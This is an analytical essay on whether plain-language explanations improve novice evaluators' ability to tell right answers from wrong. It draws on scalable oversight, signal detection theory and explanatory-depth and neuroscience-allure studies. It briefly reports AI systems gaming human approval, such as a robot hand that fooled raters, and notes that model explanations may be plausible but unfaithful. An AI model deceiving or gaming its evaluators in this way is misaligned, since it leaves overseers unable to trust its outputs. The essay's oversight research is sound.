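# Does putting expert explanations into plain language help or mislead novice evaluators?

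## The plain-language requirement and how to tell whether it helps

A novice evaluator is someone who must judge an answer they could neither produce nor check unaided, such as a patient deciding whether to believe a specialist's diagnosis or a juror hearing two forensic witnesses contradict each other. One proposed aid is a plain-language requirement, a rule that the expert, or an AI system in the expert's place, must explain the answer in words a lay reader can follow. It is hard to know whether this rule makes novices better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just readier to accept both, and a study can easily use a measure that doesn't distinguish these effects.

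Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the novice's problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers a novice who must judge between two rival experts and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert too. The novice can use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties rate them (credentials included), their interests and biases, and their past records. A plain-language requirement bears on the arguments, and Goldman doubts that arguments alone can help a novice much.

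AI has put many people in this position. Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this rewards whatever people approve of, which matches what is good only when people can tell the difference. In one case they describe, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by having people judge two-dimensional images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Similarly, people who reviewed machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

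Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. To study it, they adopted "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model with more relevant knowledge than they have, without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. There are many methods for scalable oversight, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) mentions interfaces that make review easier and protocols that split a task into parts people can check. A plain-language requirement is among the easiest review aids to adopt. The field is still young. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight as a research priority and warns that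 the same techniques could help build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

Plain language is already compulsory in some other settings. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) asks for the summaries that accompany Cochrane's medical evidence reviews to be 400 to 850 words long, with the limitations restated in ordinary words. It also asks writers to leave out jargon, confidence intervals and labels such as "low-certainty evidence". The EU's data protection law similarly obliges organizations to inform people in "clear and plain language" (*CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European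 Union press release about a customer whom a phone company turned down after an automated credit check, adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough and that the explanation must let the person understand the decision and challenge it.

### One answer, two explanations

Suppose a novice evaluator has to judge answers to the following question. Someone from the general population takes a screening test for a disease, and the result is positive. How likely is it that they have the disease? An expert answers "about 15%" and explains:

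> If 1% of the people tested have a condition, and the test detects 90% of those who have it and correctly clears 95% of those who don't, then about 15% of people who test positive have the condition. This figure doesn't apply to patients with symptoms, because they are more likely to have the condition before they are tested.

A plain version might read:

> The disease is rare, and the test is sometimes positive for healthy people. Healthy people far outnumber sick ones, so most positive results are false alarms. Of every 100 people who test positive, only about 15 have the disease.

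Comprehension is what a reader has understood. Researchers measure it with questions that have right and wrong answers, such as why most positive results are false alarms, and the plain version should do better on that question. Felt understanding is how well readers believe they have understood, which they report on a rating scale. A reader could rate their understanding of the plain version six out of seven and still wrongly assume that the 15% applies to a patient who arrives with symptoms. If 30% of such patients have the disease, the same test has a positive predictive value of about 89%. The plain version leaves out the sentence that would have warned the reader about this. Simplification loss is content that a plain version drops or changes in this way.

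Acceptance means judging an answer to be correct, whether or not it is. The 15% answer happens to be right, so a trial that used only this answer would count every "yes" as a success. To learn anything about discrimination, the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, the trial needs wrong answers as well. Here is one:

> The test finds 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. So if it picks you out, the chance that you have it is about 90 in 100.

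This explanation is as plain as the one for the right answer, but it confuses the share of sick people who test positive with the share of people with positive tests who are sick. A reader could follow each sentence, feel sure they understood it, and accept the wrong conclusion.

Goldman distinguishes two ways a statement can be esoteric. It is semantically esoteric to novices who do not understand it well enough to assess it, usually because of its technical vocabulary. It is epistemically esoteric to novices who understand it but still cannot tell whether it is true. "A specificity of 95%" is semantically esoteric to most people. The plainer version, "the test wrongly flags 5 healthy people in 100", is easy to understand, but a reader without access to the data behind the test still cannot tell whether the number is 5 or 15. Plain wording can therefore greatly improve novices' comprehension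 without improving their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Measuring discrimination

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from a general readiness to say yes. Its basic model, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, is an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a novice evaluator, the signal is that an answer is right and the report is "correct". Let H be the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Then:

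d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one. Both formulas assume that the evidence varies as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

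In a hypothetical trial, half the answers are right. One group of novices reads the expert explanations, and two other groups read plain versions written in two different ways, A and B.

| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert version | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Plain version A | 80% | 70% | 55% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
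| Plain version B | 75% | 35% | 70% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

Version A persuades the novices without making them more accurate. They accept 20 more of every hundred right answers and 20 more of every hundred wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 55%. Their d′ rises slightly, but their much lower threshold for accepting answers cancels the gain in accuracy. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have reached about 56%. Version B informs the novices, who accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

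A researcher who looked only at acceptance rates would get this trial backwards, concluding that A helps and B does not. Novices accept 55% of all answers with the expert version, 75% with A and 55% with B. Looking only at right answers would not correct the mistake, since novices accept 80% of those with A and 75% with B.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how many of the answers are right. If nine in ten were right, novices who read A would score 75%, those who read B would score 74%, and someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 90%. Leniency raises accuracy when errors are rare, but that doesn't make A better for supervision, because an evaluator's purpose is to catch the wrong answers.

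Real evaluators can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people, some of them trained doctors, made decisions with advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted their first judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right (H) and 20% of the time if it was wrong (F), which gives very roughly a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. The AI was right in about three-fifths of these disagreements, so an aid that only lowered people's threshold for accepting advice would have improved their scores. But it would not have helped them tell right advice from wrong, and the benefit would have disappeared with a less reliable AI.

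Where the threshold ought to sit therefore depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It counts the errors a person catches as hits, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, and this matters when comparing studies. It also addresses hit rates for which z is infinite. For example, a person who judges ten right answers and accepts them all has H = 100%. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

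### What rewriting can and cannot add

There is a simple argument that plain versions cannot help. Let X be the expert version, t(X) a plain version that someone produces from it without adding anything, and Y whether the answer is right. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. Rewriting a text can therefore preserve or lose information about whether the answer is right, but it cannot add any.

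Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this for explanations of AI predictions. An ideal agent, which knows how the available evidence relates to the truth and draws every inference from it, gains nothing from an explanation computed from the evidence and prediction it already has. Anyone who expects explanations to help people is therefore assuming that people fall short of this ideal, which seems a safe assumption. But nobody can score higher than the ideal agent, so if the expert explanation would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong, rewording it will not help anyone.

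The reply to the simple argument is that real readers are nowhere near the ceiling. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its decrypted text carry identical information for someone with unlimited computing power, who could always break the code. For an ordinary reader the encrypted message is worthless and the decrypted one is not. They propose a measure that reflects the difference:

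I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of prediction rules a given reader can use. The first term is the smallest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any rule in V achieves without the text, and the second is the smallest that any rule in V achieves with it. Usable information is the first term minus the second, and processing the text can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024), a later paper on the same measure, notes that a transformation makes existing information more usable but does not add new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the related idea that the same object can appear random to an observer with little computing power and structured to an observer with more.

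The screening test shows how this could work for a plain version. Compare the one above with another:

> In a group of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test finds nine of them. The other 990 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags about 50. That makes 59 positive results, and nine of them, or about 15 in 100, are from people who are sick.

Every number in this plain version follows from the three percentages in the expert version, so by the data processing inequality it adds no information. But a reader who couldn't use "specificity" can now do the division and see that 90 in 100 does not fit. The earlier plain version gave the result without the quantities needed to derive it. Both plain versions omit the warning about patients with symptoms.

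Whether simplification helps more than it harms depends on the reader. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, model an expert who must choose between a complex, accurate message and a simple, inaccurate one. Some novices in their model understand both messages and notice the inaccuracy, while others understand only the simple one and cannot notice it. The readers with the most to gain from simplification are therefore the least able to detect the inaccuracy it introduces, and an expert who wants to stay credible often cannot send each group a different message. However, they assume that the expert is competent and well-meaning, which a novice evaluator cannot do because that is what the evaluator has to judge.

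Explainers can also add background. An expert might mention that people often confuse the two percentages, or give the separate figure for patients with symptoms. This background comes from the explainer's own knowledge, so the plain version can contain more information than the expert text. An AI system that writes its explanation from scratch always draws on its own knowledge in this way. But an explainer defending a wrong answer can add background too, and will presumably choose whatever helps its case. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, caution that a plausible explanation need not faithfully report what led the model to its answer, and training on human approval may favor plausibility over faithfulness.

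A plain-language requirement helps a novice evaluator when easier decoding and any sound background the explainer adds outweigh the loss of content. It must also help the evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones, which in the notation above means that z(H) must rise by more than z(F). If the case for a wrong answer becomes as easy to follow as the case for a right one, the likely result is version A, especially because lay readers tend to believe easy texts.

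Whether the rule meets this condition may depend on what it requires. If it requires short, familiar words, the 90% answer passes unchanged. If it requires counts of people, anyone defending the 90% has to set nine sick people beside about fifty healthy ones, which makes the mistake obvious. The explainer could still defend the answer by changing a premise and claiming that the test wrongly flags only one healthy person in 1,000. The counts would then be nine sick people and one healthy one, and 90% would be the correct result of the arithmetic.

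A check against something the explainer does not control could expose that, but no choice of words will. Zhang and colleagues count an AI's reply as evidence only when the reader can carry out such a check. They give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, comparing a randomly chosen requirement with fixed records catches the fault one time in 20, whatever the AI has written to defend the schedule. For the screening test, the fixed record is the study that measured how often the test flags healthy people, and the plain version with its 1,000 imagined people does not mention that study.

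## How people judge their own understanding

Most novice evaluators have no record to check an explanation against, or no time to look for one. Many will instead trust an answer more if its explanation makes sense to them. How well this works depends on how well people can tell whether they understand something.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as the ability to say correctly what would happen if parts of a thing were different. The feeling of understanding often comes with this ability but can also occur without it. For example, a reader who understands why only 15 in 100 positive screening results are correct should be able to say that the figure would rise if the disease were more common (it would be about 67 in 100 if a tenth of the population were sick). A reader who merely feels that the explanation made sense may not be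 able to say this. The feeling also prompts people to stop looking for more information, so a novice who gets it too early will stop checking too early.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

People tend to think they can explain how something works until they try. Two Yale psychologists, Rozenblit and Keil (2002), called this tendency the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, which introduced the standard test of the feeling of understanding.

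They began by teaching participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. The training used a crossbow, according to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, with sample explanations at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and went on to explain four of them, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure and set out what happened next for each explained item:

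1. Participants wrote a detailed, step-by-step causal explanation and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber, and gave a third rating.
3. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the item beforehand.
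4. They rated how well they understood it now.

In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says that participants' ratings of their own understanding started near the middle of the scale. The ratings fell after participants wrote an explanation, after they answered the diagnostic question, and again after they read the expert text. Ylikoski adds that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

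Reading the expert text is the part of the procedure most like a novice's situation. The fall in ratings that followed is easy to misread, because participants were re-rating what they had known earlier, now that they could compare it with a good account. Only the last rating concerns what they had learned from reading, and one would expect it to go up, since they had just been told how the thing works. The diagnostic question came before the text and no test came after it, so the procedure can't show whether people judge correctly how much they have learned from an explanation. It also used only correct expert texts, so it can't show whether a wrong one would make people feel they understood.

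The basic effect has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. It is not large, though, and part of it has nothing to do with explaining. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports experiments in which some participants explained one of six things and then rated all six again, while a control group only copied out a description of a bedroom. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked one group to explain mental disorders and another to list as many of their characteristics as they could. Average ratings, on the same seven-point scale, were as follows:

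| Study | What people did between the ratings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyers, devices | Explained the device they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| | Explained a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 | −0.44 |
| | Copied out a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.19 |
| Meyers, mixed topics | Explained the topic they were rating | 4.07 | 3.86 | −0.21 |
| | Explained a different topic | 4.01 | 3.59 | −0.42 |
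| | Copied out a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | −0.15 |
| Zeveney and Marsh, mental disorders | Explained the disorder | 2.98 | 2.31 | −0.67 |
| | Listed its characteristics | 2.97 | 3.02 | +0.05 |

For devices, about half of the drop in self-rated understanding also appeared in people who had not explained anything. The remaining drop is small, around a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

### Why explanations and not facts

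Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop when people rated their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). General overconfidence would have affected these too. Ylikoski lists four reasons Keil gives for why explanations might differ:

- When a mechanism is visible, people mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they carry in their heads.
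- People who grasp what a part does may assume that they also grasp how it does it.
- It is hard to know what a finished explanation would look like, so people can't easily test themselves.
- People seldom give explanations, and so have little record of failing at them.

None of these applies to the capital of France, which a person can either name or not.

The second reason applies most directly to plain versions. The first plain version of the screening answer is true and satisfying to read, and a reader who follows it could easily believe that they also understand the arithmetic behind it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) makes a similar point about learners who watch online explainers and assume that because they understand what happens, they also understand the mechanism.

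The difference between explanations and other kinds of knowledge may be less clear-cut than the original experiments suggested. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports six preregistered experiments in which ratings did fall for familiar film plots, though still not for procedures. When the researcher mixed procedures in with the usual items, the illusion disappeared for all items. This counts against the view that the illusion is a fixed feature of how people see mechanisms.

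### Other accounts of the drop

A skeptic might say that people never overestimated their understanding, but answered a different question the first time. On this view, people who are asked how well they understand a zipper think about using one, and realize that the researcher meant how the teeth and slider work only when they are asked to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) notes that ordinary English encourages this reading, since a person who asks "how does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker wants to know how to pair it, not how short-range radio works.

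Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested the idea on 83 students, telling some of them from the start to rate their knowledge of how the devices physically work. This removed the drop in ratings for a manual air pump and reduced it for a zipper. But in the last two experiments Meyers reports, the instructions told everyone to rate their ability to give an unbroken causal chain from start to finish, and ratings still fell more than in the control group (though with mixed topics the margin was tiny for the topic people had explained). The ambiguity probably accounts for much of the illusion, but not all.

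In trials of plain explanations, the question "How well did you understand this?" is just as ambiguous. One reader may judge whether they understood the words, another whether they followed the argument, and a third whether they could now spot a mistake. Only the last kind of understanding helps an evaluator much.

Wilson discusses another suggested explanation, regression to the mean. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people rate again, because some of them were extreme by chance. But this raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it can't by itself explain why the average of a whole group falls.

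In the experiments with devices, people who explained one device also lowered their ratings of how well they understood the others. In the mixed experiment, this drop spread across mechanical devices, natural phenomena and economic questions such as how trade with China affects the average American. Wilson also found that the drop carried over to devices people had not explained, and that some of it remained a week later. The spread to unrelated topics is harder to fit with the original account. If explaining a zipper lowers ratings by showing people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers, it should not change their ratings of speedometers.

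The Waterloo thesis concludes that when an explanation goes badly, people notice particular gaps in what they know about the item and also feel less knowledgeable in general. As evidence, the further people's explanations fell short of their first rating, the more their ratings dropped, but only for the items they had explained. So part of the correction reflects gaps people found in their knowledge of the item, and part is a general loss of confidence that would have lowered their rating of any item.

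### Borrowed understanding

People may also overrate their understanding because they count other people's understanding as their own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) told participants about invented natural phenomena without explaining how they worked. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect disappeared when they heard that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so it depended on having access to the explanation.

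Searching the internet seems to have a similar effect. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found that people who had looked up explanations online became more confident that they could explain other, unrelated things. In *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated this rise in confidence, but found that people who only saw a list of search results with previews before reading the explanations were as confident as those who had searched. They attributed the rise to this early look at the material. It may make the material feel familiar, and people may mistake familiarity for knowledge.

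If people mistake society's understanding for their own, they should overestimate their own understanding less on topics that society understands less well. Zeveney and Marsh chose mental disorders for this reason. Participants agreed less that "we fully understand" disorders (3.55 out of 7) than devices (4.42), and they overestimated their own understanding of disorders less. They first rated their own understanding higher for devices, but after they tried to explain, the ratings for devices and disorders no longer differed significantly. People who thought society understood a topic well also tended to rate their own understanding higher (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4).

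These correlations are weak evidence for borrowing. They persisted after people had tried to explain, when the borrowed part should have shrunk, and they were not significant among those who explained disorders in the second experiment. The drop for disorders in that experiment was also larger than any drop Meyers reports for devices, so the size of the illusion seems to depend at least as much on the study's details as on the topic.

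In Sloman and Rabb's experiments, people rated their own understanding higher when someone else apparently understood and the explanation was available to them. A novice who receives an explanation from an expert or an AI system is in the same position. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make outside knowledge easier to reach, especially when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible but has not been confirmed.

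The nearest direct evidence on AI comes from Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They gave people without technical training a spreadsheet-like interface that showed how much each input had pushed individual predictions up or down. Forty people took part in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers in an unsupervised one. Participants generalized from a handful of explanations, each covering a single prediction, to how the whole model behaved. Their confidence in that understanding fell when the researchers probed it.

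These findings make people's sense of their own understanding a poor test of an explanation. Higher clarity ratings for plain explanations don't show that users understood more, let alone that they would notice an error. But the experiments don't establish that plain wording causes people to accept wrong answers, because none compared a plain version with an expert version or counted how often people did so. Support for that link has to come from other research, including the finding that easy texts leave lay readers more confident in their own judgment.

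### The explainer's own gaps

A plain-language requirement also affects the expert who writes the explanation. Many teachers believe that nobody really understands a subject until they have explained it to a beginner. If they are right, the requirement might improve experts' answers before any novice reads them.

Experts can overestimate how well they understand their own subject. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) compared how well people thought they could explain topics with how they rated themselves after writing full explanations. More educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but they overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major, apparently because they didn't realize how much detail they had forgotten. Fisher and Keil counted people with a degree in a subject as experts, which is a fairly low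 bar, so practicing specialists may judge themselves more accurately.

Scientists may not judge their own understanding much better than lay people do. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay understanding as coarse, full of gaps and overestimated, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. Ylikoski argues that scientists are in some ways worse placed than the people in the experiments, because at the edge of knowledge they have no expert text to compare themselves with. They also rely on colleagues in other specialties whose competence they cannot judge directly, so they judge them by reputation instead, much as Goldman's novices do.

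Whether a plain-language requirement would expose these gaps depends on the kind of explanation it asks for. Participants lowered their ratings when they had to explain how a disorder's symptoms develop, but not when they listed its features. A rule that asks for short sentences and familiar words can be met with a list, so an expert who has forgotten the mechanism could write a readable paragraph that leaves it out and never notice the gap.

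### Explaining the answer back

The obvious remedy is to ask evaluators to explain the answer back before they judge it. This is based on the best-replicated result in this literature, that people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, an MIT thesis, replicated this drop for political policies in a much larger sample than earlier studies used.

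It is much less clear that people then judge better. In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported that explaining how a policy works made people's political views more moderate, which suggested that people change their beliefs when they notice their own ignorance. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports close replications with 306, 405 and 343 people, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's atlas of replications lists another failed replication in 2023, under the entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Apparently, people can learn that they don't understand a policy and still support it just as strongly.

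When trying to explain something does change how people respond to others' opinions, it is uncertain whether they become more or less receptive. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues found over five studies that people normally give economists' views no more weight than the general public's. People became more receptive to the economists after trying and failing to explain something, even when the topic was irrelevant to the economic question. The hypothesis in the MIT thesis was that explaining would similarly make people more open to persuasion on policy, but according to its title, the opposite happened.

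Greater deference is good if the experts are usually right, but it could be a problem for novice evaluators, because they are supposed to be judging the expert's answer. A novice who has just failed to explain an answer back may doubt the answer, or may doubt their own ability to judge it and trust the expert. The first reaction raises their threshold for accepting an answer and the second lowers it, but they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the first happens more with wrong answers or the second more with right ones. Testing this would require a trial in which half the novices explain each answer back before judging it, and researchers compare d′, a measure of this ability, between the groups.

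Asking evaluators to explain an answer back would probably work better if the text were taken away first. An evaluator who can still see the text can copy its structure, which is Keil's point about visible mechanisms. Even without the text, some wrong answers are easy to explain back. A novice could repeat the case for the wrong answer of 90% to the screening question without hesitating, and become more convinced of it.

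A diagnostic question would be harder to answer without understanding the test. If someone who had read the 90% answer were asked how many healthy people in 1,000 the test would flag, they would lack the information to answer and might wonder why the explanation left it out. But someone has to know to ask this question. Rozenblit and Keil used questions that experts consider central to understanding the device, and a novice evaluator will often be unable to come up with such questions.

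## Explanations made more technical than they need to be

Readers who can't check an explanation may judge it by how scientific it sounds. If irrelevant technical detail makes bad explanations look good, requiring plain language could help novices simply by removing it. This is probably the best argument for the requirement. Psychologists have tested many times whether such detail has this effect, usually by adding irrelevant remarks about the brain to explanations of human behavior.

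### The 2008 experiments

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues published the original study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, in 2008. They described 18 well-established psychological findings and wrote a good and a bad explanation for each, in versions with and without irrelevant neuroscience. Most of the good explanations were the ones researchers actually give. The bad ones were circular restatements of the finding.

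One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people "have trouble switching their point of view". The bad one was that they "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The versions with neuroscience began by attributing the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge" and then gave the same explanations. Knowing where in the brain a mistake happens doesn't explain why people make it.

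Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3. The 81 novices gave these average ratings:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 0.74 |

The novices preferred the good explanations with or without the neuroscience. But adding it raised their ratings of bad explanations by 0.89 points and hardly changed their ratings of good ones, so the gap shrank by more than half. The neuroscience seems to have made the novices worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, not only more lenient.

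In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) note that the study also included 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. The students, like the novices, rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with the irrelevant sentence than without it.

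### Length, wording and jargon

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out that the versions with neuroscience were also longer and that the extra words hid the circularity. Without those words, the bad explanation said that the curse of knowledge happens *because* people make more mistakes about what others know, which is plainly circular. With them, "because" introduced the brain circuitry, and the restatement followed in a separate sentence, where it was no longer presented as the explanation. A reader might also take the brain circuitry for a real cause, so the added text would seem to supply content that the shorter version lacked.

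Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated some of these possibilities in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, using four of the original findings. In their first experiment, they padded the explanations without neuroscience and trimmed the ones with it, so each kind had a long and a short version. Neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent, so length does not explain the appeal of neuroscience. But empty padding raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did, and a plain-language version can contain a lot of it.

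A later experiment tested the effects of neuroscience and jargon separately. Some participants read explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", while others read versions with generic terms such as "brain scans". Average ratings were about 0.29 for both, against −0.03 for explanations that did not mention the brain. Requiring writers only to translate their terms into plain language would therefore not have reduced the bias. They would have had to cut the irrelevant statement altogether.

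Weisberg and colleagues also showed people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. This comes closer to measuring discrimination than separate ratings do:

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | How often people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

Going by these figures, cutting the neuroscience from the bad explanation would improve people's choices by about 12 percentage points. But people did at least as well when both explanations contained neuroscience as when neither did, so it did harm only when it gave the bad explanation an advantage. The experiments didn't test neuroscience in the good explanation alone, where the same bias would presumably have helped. Deleting irrelevant material therefore helps evaluators if people with poor explanations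 are more likely to include it. That seems plausible, but these experiments can't show it because the researchers decided where to put the neuroscience.

The effect also came mostly from undergraduates. Among online workers, the difference between the last two rows was not significant. When asked for their reasons, many people treated talk about the brain as a sign of quality, and one wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". An online worker dismissed such talk as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

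### Does it hurt discrimination or only raise ratings?

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students in total. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end, so it could not interrupt or disguise the circular statement. They also compared it with irrelevant sentences from other fields, such as the claim that industrialization influences how people perceive complex objects. The table shows how much neuroscience raised ratings on a seven-point scale, and how much higher students rated good explanations than circular ones.

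| Experiment | Neuroscience compared with | Gain from neuroscience | Gain from a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (91 students) | No added sentence | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2 (90 students) | No added sentence | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| | Social science | 0.31 | |
| 3 (96 students) | Social science | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| | Natural science or mathematics | 0.33 | |
| 4 (108 students) | Social science | 0.29 | 0.54 |
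| | Natural science or mathematics | 0.36 | |

In the first experiment, adding one irrelevant sentence about neuroscience raised ratings more than giving a real explanation instead of none. Sentences from genetics, physics or mathematics had a much smaller effect, even though students admired the natural sciences. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, and so find neuroscience especially relevant to psychology. If they are right, chemical or legal jargon may not have an effect of the same size.

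In all four experiments, the neuroscience raised ratings of good and circular explanations by similar amounts, unlike in the 2008 study. If irrelevant material makes every explanation look better, a plain-language requirement that removes it will make readers stricter but no better at telling good explanations from bad. Students who did well on logic problems were often better at separating good explanations from circular ones, but the neuroscience swayed them about as much as it swayed other students.

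Väth and colleagues report two more replications, with different results. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation in class, on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one barely changed, from −0.04 to 0.07. The gap between the good and bad explanations shrank, as it had in the original study, but this time because students rated the good explanation lower. These ratings cover only one item, though, and the pattern varied a lot from year to year.

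In their preregistered online study, 430 people with varying levels of expertise rated explanations of the 18 findings. They estimated that a good explanation doubled the odds of a higher rating, and that irrelevant neuroscience did the same among readers whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. Its appeal fell with expertise, and it slightly lowered ratings from people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. Again, neuroscience did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones, but the study recruited far fewer people than planned and could have missed a modest difference. Experts were not significantly better than others at separating good explanations from circular ones.

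Studies have firmly established that irrelevant neuroscience raises lay readers' ratings of explanations, but not that it makes readers worse at telling good explanations from bad. Some of the disagreement may come from the materials. In the online study, ratings varied about as much with the finding being explained as with whether the explanation was good or bad.

### Satisfaction and belief

Brain images had much less effect than text about the brain. McCabe and Castel reported, also in 2008, that a brain image made an accompanying science article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated that study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They combined their data with the original and estimated that an image adds 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that a picture added only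 0.05 points once the text mentioned the brain.

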